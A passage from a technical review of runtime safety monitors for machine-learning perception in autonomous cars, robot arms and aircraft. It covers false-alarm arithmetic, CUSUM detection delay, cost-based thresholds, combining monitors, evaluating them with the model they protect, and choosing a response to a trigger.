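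Published false-alarm rates also use different units. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested an alarm for predicting when drivers would disengage a car's automation. At one setting, the alarm was false in 5.3 per cent of short intervals but in 10.0 per cent of the longer windows that contain them, and it caught 57 per cent of 308 disengagements. At a stricter setting, it was false in 2.3 per cent of windows but caught only 33 per cent of the disengagements, and 20 per cent at least a second ahead. According to the paper, none of these is a false-alarm rate per hour of driving, the figure an operator needs.

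Counting false alarms by frame can also exaggerate how often they occur, since one confusing situation may set off many in a row. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats such a run as a single event and sets its thresholds to allow 0.5, 1 or 2 false events a minute. Even the strictest threshold allows 30 an hour. That rate might be acceptable if each alarm only made the car drive a little more cautiously, but not if it made the car stop, because false alarms would then stop it every two minutes on average.

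The rarity of harmful shifts matters as much as exposure. Suppose one hour of driving in 1,000 contains a harmful shift, and a monitor triggers in 95 per cent of those hours and in 1 per cent of the rest. Over 1,000 hours it produces an average of 0.95 true triggers and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its triggers are true. Detecting every harmful shift would barely change this figure, but cutting the false trigger rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of hours without a harmful shift would raise it to about 49 per cent.

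### Testing the 10 per cent rule

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose a trigger that fires when the fleet's rate of missed pedestrians exceeds the rate in the test results by 10 per cent. They don't give a test rate, so we assume 2 misses per 1,000 miles. We also assume that misses occur independently and that every miss is counted.

If staff check the count every 1,000 miles, the limit is 2.2 misses. Misses come in whole numbers, so the trigger fires at three or more. This happens in 32 per cent of windows if the rate is unchanged and in 38 per cent if it has truly risen by 10 per cent, so a trigger is almost no evidence of a rise. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day completes ten windows a day and would get about three false triggers in that time.

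Longer windows remove the false triggers but expose another fault in the rule:

| Miles between checks | Fires with no change | Fires after a true 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 48% |
| 450,000 | 0.15% | 49% |

A limit set 10 per cent above the test rate misses a 10 per cent rise about half the time, however long the window, because the count is as likely to fall below the limit as above it. The limit has to lie between the test rate and the rate the engineers want to detect. With a window of about 450,000 miles, a limit 5.5 per cent above the test rate gives a 5 per cent chance of a false trigger and a 90 per cent chance of catching a 10 per cent rise. The example fleet takes 45 days to drive that far.

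The test rate is an estimate. If the developers drove 100,000 test miles, they counted about 200 misses, and a count of that size typically varies by 7 per cent through chance. A test with unusually few misses could therefore put an unchanged fleet close to the limit from its first day. The method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, allows for this by comparing bounds on the two rates instead of the raw rates. Engineers divide the permitted chance of a false trigger between the two bounds, for example 2.5 per cent for each.

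Hawkins and Ryan Conmy offer their figure as an illustration, and they list a badly defined criterion, "essentially a false positive problem", as one possible explanation when the trigger fires. Copying the rule into a safety case without doing this arithmetic would lead to several such false positives a day.

### Run length and detection delay

A 5 per cent false-trigger rate describes one test. A fleet monitor runs for years, so its designers set the average run length instead. A longer run length costs detection delay, and for a sequential test such as CUSUM the approximate relation is

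delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I.

Both times are in numbers of observations. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence for the change that one observation supplies once the change has happened:

I = average over the changed data of ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)),

where p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the probabilities of observation x before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the relation to errors in generated text, explains it as a budget. The chosen run length fixes how much evidence the detector must collect before it may trigger, and dividing by the evidence per observation gives the waiting time.

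Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured detection delay in the worst case, where the change arrives at the least favourable moment after the least favourable history. He proved that as the run length (the mean time to a false alarm) grows, the smallest delay any method can achieve is approximately ln(run length)/I, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the post-change distribution from the pre-change one. CUSUM achieves this bound. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) review the proof in *Beyond boundaries*. Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every run length. These proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, conditions that seldom hold on a road.

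For counts whose average rises from λ₀ to λ₁ per window, the divergence is

I = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀).

In one example, each window covers 1,000 miles, there are 2 misses per window before the change, and the average run length is 10,000 windows, or 10 million miles. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2.

| Change | Evidence per window (I) | Approximate delay | Time for the example fleet |
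|---|---|---|---|
| 10% rise, from 2 to 2.2 | 0.0097 | 950,000 miles | 95 days |
| Doubling, from 2 to 4 | 0.77 | 12,000 miles | just over a day |

A doubling is ten times as large a change as a 10 per cent rise, but each window provides 80 times as much evidence of it. The run length affects the delay much less, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length. Making false triggers ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only a quarter.

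The formula sets the threshold higher than necessary for the small change. A CUSUM threshold of 9.2 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 windows, but the actual average is nearer a million because each window provides so little evidence. Engineers can lower the threshold until simulated runs without a change average 10,000 windows. That threshold is about 4.5 by a standard approximation, and the resulting delay is about 370,000 miles, or 37 days. For the doubling, the same correction only reduces the delay from 12,000 miles to about 10,000. If a safety case can't allow a 10 per cent rise to go undetected for five weeks, this fleet needs a more informative measurement than the count, because no threshold that keeps false alarms this rare will detect the rise soon enough.

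### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

The usual 5 per cent level has no special standing in a safety case. Engineers can instead ask when acting is better than carrying on. Let p be the probability, given the monitor's score, that the hazard is real. Let B be the harm that the response prevents if it is, and C the cost of the response if it isn't. Acting has the lower expected cost when pB > (1 − p)C, which means

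p > C / (B + C).

With invented costs, suppose that a needless slowdown costs 1 unit and a needless stop costs 20. If the hazard is real, slowing down prevents 200 units of harm and stopping prevents 1,000. The best response then depends on p as follows:

| Probability that the hazard is real | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Carry on |
| 0.5% to 2.3% | Slow down |
| Above 2.3% | Stop |

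If stopping were the only response, the car should carry on until the probability reached 2 per cent. The less disruptive response lets the monitor act on evidence four times weaker. This is the case for several trigger levels, such as the three operating modes in Vardal and colleagues' sign-reading example, each with a threshold that matches how disruptive its response is.

By the same calculation, a monitor can be worth having even if most of its triggers are false. Only 9 per cent of triggers from the monitor described earlier are true, but a stop would still be justified with these values. B and C are hard to estimate realistically. C has to include the risk of collision, for example, because a needless stop on a fast road can cause one.

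Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out such a balance for simulated robot arms. When a monitor predicts that an arm will fail at its task, the system can stop, reset the scene and start again. A correct alarm saves the time that the arm would have wasted, and a false alarm costs a reset and another attempt. The highest false-alarm rate at which acting on the alarms still pays is

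f* = (p / (1 − p)) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm).

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, and the average saving counts undetected failures as zero. In one of their two main conditions, 13.7 per cent of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88 per cent of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. They counted the time of a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset, so stopping a failure with 87 steps left saved less than a tenth of a reset. To break even, the monitor could raise false alarms on at most 1.01 per cent of successful attempts, but it raised them on 7.25 per cent. Acting on its alarms was therefore worse than ignoring them. Across the two main conditions, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent.

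These limits on the false-trigger rate are low because a failure in the experiments only caused a timeout, and nobody was in front of the arm. In a vehicle, a true trigger can prevent far more harm, and the acceptable false-trigger rate rises in proportion.

The effect of a lower-cost response probably carries over better. When the same alarms triggered a short scripted recovery (the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and backed away before trying again), the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even so, in the main conditions no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also chose each threshold to minimise cost on separate validation data, but in five of eight cases the chosen threshold raised no alarms on the test data.

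A threshold may also give a different false-alarm rate on new data than on the validation data engineers used to set it. One of the monitors had a target of 5 per cent false alarms and produced 26.5 per cent on held-out tasks. Operators therefore have to keep measuring the rate after release.

### Requiring several alarms in succession

Vardal and colleagues suggest that a monitor could wait for several high-risk images before it warns, since a single misread sign may not affect the car. At 10 frames a second, if false alarms occurred independently on 1 per cent of frames, requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce them from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours. The wait would add only 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres.

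Frames from a moving car are not independent, however. A reflection that triggers a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose that 1 per cent of normal frames still cause a false alarm, but that after each false alarm the next frame has an 80 per cent chance of another. The 360 flagged frames an hour then form about 72 separate runs, 46 of which last at least three frames. Requiring three flagged frames in a row, which removed almost all the false alarms when frames were independent, now removes only about a third of the runs.

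Spacing the three frames a second apart would make them closer to independent, but the car would travel 28 metres before the trigger. *TRIM*'s results are consistent with correlation between nearby frames. When the monitor used eight frames, spanning 3.5 seconds, instead of one, its false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection fell only from 83 to 77 per cent.

Hysteresis can also steady a trigger by using one threshold to raise an alarm and another to clear it. With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it switches the alarm on and off repeatedly. With two, the alarm keeps its current state until the score has clearly moved. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses hysteresis in a monitor for social driving rules, such as stopping for a school bus. Hysteresis does not help with a false alarm whose score is well past both thresholds.

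### Combining monitors

Engineers who have two monitors can raise a trigger when either fires (OR) or only when both do (AND). Suppose that each monitor detects 90 per cent of the hours with a harmful shift and fires falsely in 1 per cent of the others, and that their errors are independent. With one harmful hour in 1,000, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful hours detected | False triggers per 1,000 hours | Share of triggers that are true |
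|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Either of two | 99% | 20 | 5% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.1 | 89% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 0.3 | 77% |

The favourable result in the last row depends on the monitors being independent. If low sun caused half of each monitor's false alarms and always affected both, the AND rule would produce 5 false triggers per 1,000 hours instead of 0.1, and the share of triggers that are true would fall from 89 to 14 per cent. Shared causes also limit the OR rule, because adding a second monitor doesn't help if it misses the same shifts as the first.

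The choice between OR and AND again depends on how disruptive the response is. OR suits a minor response such as slowing down, where a miss is the main worry, while AND suits a disruptive one such as withdrawing a fleet from service. A design can use both, slowing the car when one monitor raises an alarm and stopping it when two do.

### Sharing a false-trigger budget

Running many monitors across a fleet is a large-scale OR rule. Suppose 100 cars each have 20 monitors and drive eight hours a day. If every monitor has an average run length of one week, or 56 hours of driving, the operations team receives about 2,000 false triggers a week. To cut that to one a week, each monitor must have an average run length of 2,000 weeks, or about 112,000 hours of driving. To first order, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so it becomes only about three times as long (ln 112,000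 is 11.6 and ln 56 is 4.0).

The false-trigger budget is simple to divide because the average total is the sum of the monitors' averages, even when the monitors are correlated. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, notes that controlling the run length of each data stream roughly controls the average number of false alarms across all of them. A monitor should get a larger share of the budget if it guards against a severe hazard or triggers only a response that causes little disruption.

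An average doesn't show how triggers cluster, though. One thunderstorm can set off monitors on every car in a city, and a surge of requests can overload the people who answer them, as happened in San Francisco (see the section on responses). *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) therefore instead limits the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window, such as any 30 days. It sets the threshold by simulation because standard corrections were either too cautious or failed to achieve the promised rate.

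A long average run length is also little evidence that a particular report is true, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to trigger eventually, and if nothing has changed, that first trigger is false however long it took. They propose limiting the expected error divided by the expected monitoring time. A team that accepts an average of 0.5 false reports in 5,000 hours would set the limit at 0.0001 per hour. The bound of 0.5 holds even if the team uses the incoming data to decide when to stop and report, provided the expected monitoring time stays within 5,000 hours. One of their procedures also lowers the threshold for the other streams when several show strong evidence of a change, which suits a fault that affects many cars.

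When a fault affects every car, engineers can pool the whole fleet's data. A single car would need about 12 years to drive the 450,000 miles that the fleet covers in 45 days. But pooling hides a fault in one vehicle. If one car in 100 has a loose camera and its miss rate doubles, the fleet's rate rises by 1 per cent, and a fixed test with the same error rates would need about 43 million miles to detect the change. A separate CUSUM for that car would need roughly 12,000 miles, or four months. Both are too slow for a loose camera, so the car needs a direct check of the camera's alignment. Fleets need monitors at both levels, and the two levels share one false-alarm budget.

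### When people stop responding

The calculations so far assume that somebody acts on every trigger. Alyamani et al. (2024) cite earlier research in which frequent false alarms eroded drivers' trust, so that they ignored alerts or reacted less urgently to genuine ones. Vardal and colleagues expect false alarms from safety monitors to have the same effect and add that people may switch the monitors off, but they present this as a concern and give no data on how often it happens. Missed events also reduce trust, sometimes more than false alarms do.

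When a person has to respond to each trigger, a more sensitive threshold can give less protection, because staff may start dismissing triggers that come too often. If a monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful shifts but staff dismiss half of its triggers without looking, they investigate only 47.5 per cent of those shifts. A less sensitive monitor that detects 70 per cent does better if its triggers are rare enough for staff to investigate every one. Automatic responses don't depend on staff attention, but the managers who pay for needless stops may lose patience and raise the threshold or disable the monitor. Recording how many triggers staff dismiss and every change to the threshold would at least let whoever maintains the safety case see these problems.

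## Testing the monitor together with the system it protects

Engineers have to test the model and the monitor as one system and compare it with the same system without the monitor. A detector's score on a labelled test set measures how often it is right about individual inputs, but not how many accidents the monitor prevents or how much useful driving is lost because of it. Some model errors are harmless. Ferreira and colleagues note that a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive no differently. Some correct alarms come too late to help, and a single false alarm can end a journey.

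### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this comparison. They score three systems on the same test cases: the model alone, the model with its monitor, and an ideal system whose model is always right. Each system gets an average safety score S and an average mission score M, which reflects the useful work it does. Then

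safety gain = S(monitored) − S(alone),

residual hazard = S(ideal) − S(monitored),

availability cost = M(alone) − M(monitored).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to S(ideal) − S(alone), the hazard of the model without a monitor. That sum can't depend on the monitor, so readers can use it to check published results. When Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors for one object detector, the sum ranged from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between those monitors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

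In the simplest scoring, an image scores 0 for safety if the monitor lets a wrong output through, and 0 for the mission if the monitor rejects a correct one. Otherwise it scores 1. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor rejects 100 of the errors and 300 correct outputs:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 500 | 300 |
| Model is wrong | 100 | 100 |

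The safety gain is 100/1,000 = 0.10, the residual hazard is also 0.10, and the availability cost is 0.30. The monitor catches 100 errors, half of the total, but a monitor that rejected 400 images at random would catch 80 on average, with an availability cost of 0.32. Among the 600 outputs that the real monitor accepts, 16.7 per cent are wrong, compared with 20 per cent without a monitor.

This scoring treats every error as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit is much worse than misreading a 30 as a 20. In a simulator, engineers can score the consequences instead. To show the difference, the researchers built a scenario in the driving simulator CARLA in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A pedestrian detector controls an emergency brake, and a monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or the detections change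 implausibly between frames. They ran the scenario 53 times, mostly with faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels in the images, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions, and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and seldom interfered. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in eight of the 53 runs. The monitor prevented only four of those collisions, and it cut the time the car spent moving by 80 per cent. The reduction was so large because the car stayed stopped after the first alarm. The monitor raised false alarms on 6.5 per cent of frames. If these were independent, the first would come, on average, about 15 frames into a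 220-frame run.

A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. The monitor checks the landing zones that a vision model proposes, and if it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute from wherever it is. The monitor removed 80 per cent of the hazard when judged by the zones it rejected, but about a third when judged by where the drone would land. It could increase the hazard when it rejected a good zone and no other was available.

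### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to the runway detector introduced earlier, which helps an aircraft work out its position during landing. They started with 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and kept the 64 per cent that met the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. They trained a small, fast object detector (YOLOv5-n) on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

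The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, each showing one runway. The researchers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70 per cent of the total area they covered. By this standard, 86.9 per cent of the detector's detections were correct (a precision of 0.869), and it found 78.1 per cent of the runways (a recall of 0.781). An image counted as an error if it contained a missed runway or a false detection, and the residual hazard without a monitor was 0.202. These figures don't quite agree, because a recall of 0.781 with one runway per image implies errors in at least 21.9 per cent of images. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison of monitors.

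The ODD monitor required, for example, that the aircraft be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees. The OOD monitor rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor was a box monitor on the detector's last internal layer. The results on ordinary test images were:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
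|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but that availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

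The benefit looks smaller still when compared with random rejection. The three monitors together rejected 41 per cent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082 instead of 0.097. Of the images they accepted, 17.7 per cent were errors, compared with 17.6 per cent for the ODD and OMS monitors alone. Errors were no more common among the extra images the OOD monitor rejected than among those it accepted, so on ordinary images it did no better than chance once the other two were in place.

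The ODD monitor also looks weak by this measure, but it is meant to keep the system within the limits of the safety case, whether or not the detector is right. Much of the lost availability comes from enforcing those limits, and engineers could reduce this loss by training and testing the detector on a wider ODD.

### Why the ranking changes on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths to every test image. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not respond. Four of the 16 conditions show how differently the other two monitors behaved:

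| Test images | Hazard without a monitor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Strong random noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

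On ordinary images, the OMS monitor had the same safety gain as the OOD monitor at less than half the cost. In fog and noise, the OOD monitor had by far the larger safety gain. The OOD monitor checks only the image, so it responds to fog whether or not the fog causes detection errors. The detector's errors on ordinary images have little to do with brightness or contrast, but strong corruption both changes the image and causes errors.

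The OOD monitor achieved its perfect record on strong noise by rejecting every image. In seven of the 15 corrupted conditions, it rejected more than 98 per cent of images. Rejecting almost everything may be right under strong noise, when the detector is wrong four times out of five. But in strong fog the detector was right on 71 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too.

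The OMS monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors under strong noise. Dario and colleagues explain that corruption disturbs the internal signals the monitor relies on. The monitor also examines only the boxes the detector produces, so if noise hides the runway completely, it probably has nothing to check. The researchers recommend using the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the OMS monitor on the rest.

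Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the hazard, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor still rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same share as without blur. The four image properties it uses evidently did not reflect the change.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. But because they are rare, almost all of the availability cost arises in normal operation. If one image in 100 had strong fog and the rest were ordinary, the OOD monitor's availability cost would be 0.155, with 96 per cent of it coming from ordinary images. A single ranking of monitors is therefore meaningless without a stated mixture of conditions. Engineers should report results for ordinary and shifted conditions separately, then weight each by the frequency assumed in the safety case.

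### When the model and the monitor fail together

A monitor helps only where it succeeds while the model fails. The accident rate of the whole vehicle is

accidents per km = hazards per km × (1 − coverage),

where the hazards are situations in which the model would cause an accident, and coverage is the share of them in which the monitor prevents it. It is tempting to measure the monitor's coverage once and reuse it for each new version of the model. But coverage depends on which hazards the model creates, and retraining changes them.

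Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of a model's dangerous errors on blurred images but only 10 per cent of those on clear ones. The table gives invented numbers of dangerous errors over a fixed distance:

| | Before retraining | After retraining on blurred images | The same, with new errors on clear images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on blurred images | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors on clear images | 20 | 20 | 30 |
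| All errors | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Errors the monitor catches | 78 | 21 | 22 |
| Coverage | 78% | 53% | 44% |
| Errors that remain | 22 | 19 | 28 |

In the middle column, retraining removes 60 errors, but the monitor would have caught 57 of them, so the vehicle is only slightly safer. In the last column, the vehicle is more dangerous even though the model makes half as many errors as before.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a conventional program used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four traffic levels and four random variations. The second and fifth versions compare as follows:

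| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version drove better than the second at every traffic level, but the monitored car crashed more often with the fifth. The increase in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance, but with twice as many vehicles the crash rate rose by 18 per cent. Reusing the second version's coverage would have given a predicted average of 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth version, but the actual rate was 0.174.

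The drivers were very immature, crashing every few kilometres, and the monitored car was still safer with the fifth version than with the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is, but that is enough to rule out a safety argument that assumes constant coverage. The monitor's coverage fell even though it used a different sensor and a different kind of software from the driver, as is usually advised to keep failures independent.

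Retraining can also fix some of a model's failures and introduce others. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a network that steers a taxiing aircraft failed much less often on its training runway after further training on its known failures. On a runway in Atlanta, the retrained network did better than the original from some starting positions and worse from others. A monitor tuned to the original failures could miss the new ones.

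### Designing the test

A test should include shifts that the monitor's developers never used. If they tuned it on haze and blur, the testers could add glare, a cracked lens and an unfamiliar city. The tuning and testing can be repeated with a different kind of shift left out of the tuning each time, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. Places can be left out in the same way, such as some of the runways in the landing study.

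Simulated degradation is easy to produce and repeat, but it shows only the effects that somebody programmed. Real recordings include effects that nobody anticipated, although Ferreira and colleagues caution that they never cover every threat. Real data can also easily be left out of a test. The public dataset in the landing study included images from real landings, but Dario and colleagues used only the synthetic ones because their detector had been trained only on synthetic images. Testers could also degrade real equipment deliberately, as Torens and colleagues did when they put tape over a drone's lens.

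Recorded images can't show how the vehicle would respond to an alarm. Testing that response requires closed-loop trials, in which the monitor's output affects the vehicle and the vehicle's movement affects what its sensors record next. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq et al. in which simulation revealed several safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

Driving a scenario twice, with and without the monitor, can be misleading. An early false alarm may slow the car so that it never meets the pedestrian, and the monitor gets credit for preventing an accident it did not detect. Terrosi and colleagues avoided this by recording each run without the monitor and replaying the same actions with it. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and counted earlier alerts as false alarms. Such a replay can't reveal accidents that the monitor causes, such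 as a rear-end collision after needless braking. A complete test therefore also needs free-running trials that compare the total number of accidents with the monitor on and off.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a more flexible form of replay for their simulated robot arms. They saved the full state of the simulator and the robot's software every few steps, then restarted from the same moment with different responses, 128,340 times in all. In 3,000 checks of the replay, the arm repeated its recorded movement exactly, but a stricter check showed that some restarts had given the robot different camera noise from the original run. The team corrected the fault and repeated the affected tests.

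Their results also show why a test needs very simple monitors for comparison. Every failed attempt ran to the 220-step time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing only the early part of each attempt, one real monitor's area under the curve fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The real monitors beat the reference value in 61 of 75 comparisons by standard measures of detection and timing. But acting on their alarms did not clearly lead to smaller losses than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons.

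Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the response it triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define a recoverability horizon, the last moment at which a response still has a high enough chance of success, set at one half in their main tests. Of 66 failed attempts under one robot controller, only 14 had such a horizon if the arm carried on as before, compared with 34 if it could also back away and try again. With both options, the typical horizon was step 64, while the monitor described earlier raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Alarms at random times also came after the horizon in about 73 per cent of the recoverable failures, because the horizon was often so early, so lateness alone does not make a monitor worse than chance.

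For a car, the deadline depends on the braking distance, and the delay includes the monitor's own computing time. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres while a monitor takes half a second to run. Testers should measure this delay on the vehicle's own computer under full load, since a monitor that runs quickly in a laboratory may have to share processing time and memory with the driving software.

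Finally, testers should break the monitor itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five ways in which monitors fail and asks developers to specify what happens in each case. An engineer could turn the list into tests like these:

| Weakness | Fault to inject | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | Disconnect one camera from the monitor | The car treats that camera's output as unchecked |
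| Stale information | Repeat an old frame for two seconds | The monitor notices the old timestamp |
| Incorrect threshold | Load settings from an earlier model | The system refuses to start |
| Service interruption | Stop the monitor or cut the link to the fleet centre | The car detects the silence, and its on-board protection still works |
| Alert overload | Raise triggers on 100 cars at once | The most serious ones still reach a person in time |

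Testing what happens when the monitor stops running is especially important because a crashed monitor raises no alarms, just like a working monitor that has found nothing wrong. The car can distinguish the two if the monitor regularly signals that it is still running.

### How much operation supports a claim

A claim about false triggers needs operation without a harmful shift, and a claim about detection needs harmful shifts. If no false trigger occurs in T hours, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. If the monitor detects all of n independent shifts, they can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least a share p of such shifts once pⁿ is 0.05 or less. Each false trigger or missed shift in the test raises the amount required:

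| Claim, at 95% confidence | None in the test | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one false trigger per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4,700 hours | 6,300 hours |
| At least 90% of harmful shifts detected in time | 29 shifts | 46 shifts | 61 shifts |
| At least 95% detected in time | 59 shifts | 93 shifts | 124 shifts |
| At least 99% detected in time | 299 shifts | 473 shifts | 628 shifts |

Engineers have to fix the length of the test in advance. If they keep testing until the numbers look good, the stated confidence no longer holds.

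The example fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day, covers 3,000 hours in less than four days. But four days in one city may include only one kind of weather, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Stricter targets take much longer to test. The earlier budget of one false trigger a week across the fleet required an average run length of 112,000 hours for each monitor. If engineers combine the hours from all the cars' copies of a monitor, they need 336,000 hours without a false trigger, or 14 months, to show that one type of monitor meets this target. They can shorten the wait by running a new monitor on recordings of past driving, if the sensors have not changed.

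Tests of detection should count separate shifts rather than frames, because a thousand frames from one fog bank are one shift. Dario and colleagues' 2,212 test images likewise show only 79 runways, and images of the same runway are very similar. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran hundreds of test attempts, all variations on ten basic tasks. When they allowed for this grouping, the 95 per cent interval for one monitor's excess cost became more than twice as wide.

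The test shifts also have to match the conditions the claim covers. Fifty-nine successes in fog support a claim only about fog, so separate claims at that level for fog, glare, blur, a loose camera and an unfamiliar city would need 295 shifts. Natural shifts are slow to collect. If one hour in 1,000 contains a harmful shift, the fleet needs about 74 days to encounter 59 of them. Somebody also has to identify those hours without relying on the monitor, or the shifts it misses won't be counted. Staged shifts are faster to collect, but they test the monitor only on conditions the testers thought of.

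Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the model and monitor together whenever the model changes. A company that updates its model every month would never encounter 59 natural shifts with any one version, so for each release, its evidence of how well the monitor detects shifts would have to come mainly from staged shifts and simulation.

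## Choosing the response to a trigger

Once a monitor has raised a trigger, the vehicle or its operator has to do something other than carry on as before. Every alternative needs certain conditions to work, and each can be hazardous:

| Response | What it needs | When it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or keep out of an area | A danger that shrinks with speed, or a way around it | On a fast road, where following traffic may hit a slow car |
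| Change to another sensor or controller | A backup that still works in the new conditions | If the backup detects less or has the same fault |
| Ask a remote operator | A connection and a free member of staff | If the car waits for its answer in traffic |
| Hand over to a driver | An attentive person and several seconds | If the driver has too little time to understand the situation |
| Stop | A safe place to stop within reach | In a traffic lane, on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance |

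Stopping prevents a car from running into anything, but other vehicles can still hit it. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Tesla was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle struck it from behind and killed the Tesla's driver. Whatever made the car stop, the crash shows the danger of being stationary on a freeway.

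The engineering standard SAE J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to that concept. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of the standard, which relies on a person as the fallback, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

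In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, the truck company Aurora (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a truck must remain safe even if no remote specialist answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. An aircraft in flight cannot pull over, so its designers need a fallback that keeps it flying or brings it down safely.

### The time budget

A response has to take effect before the harm occurs, so the time to harm limits the total time available for detection, decision, alert and response. For example, a car travelling at a constant 30 m/s (108 km/h) in fog with 150 metres of visibility reaches a stationary vehicle in its lane 5 seconds after that vehicle comes into view.

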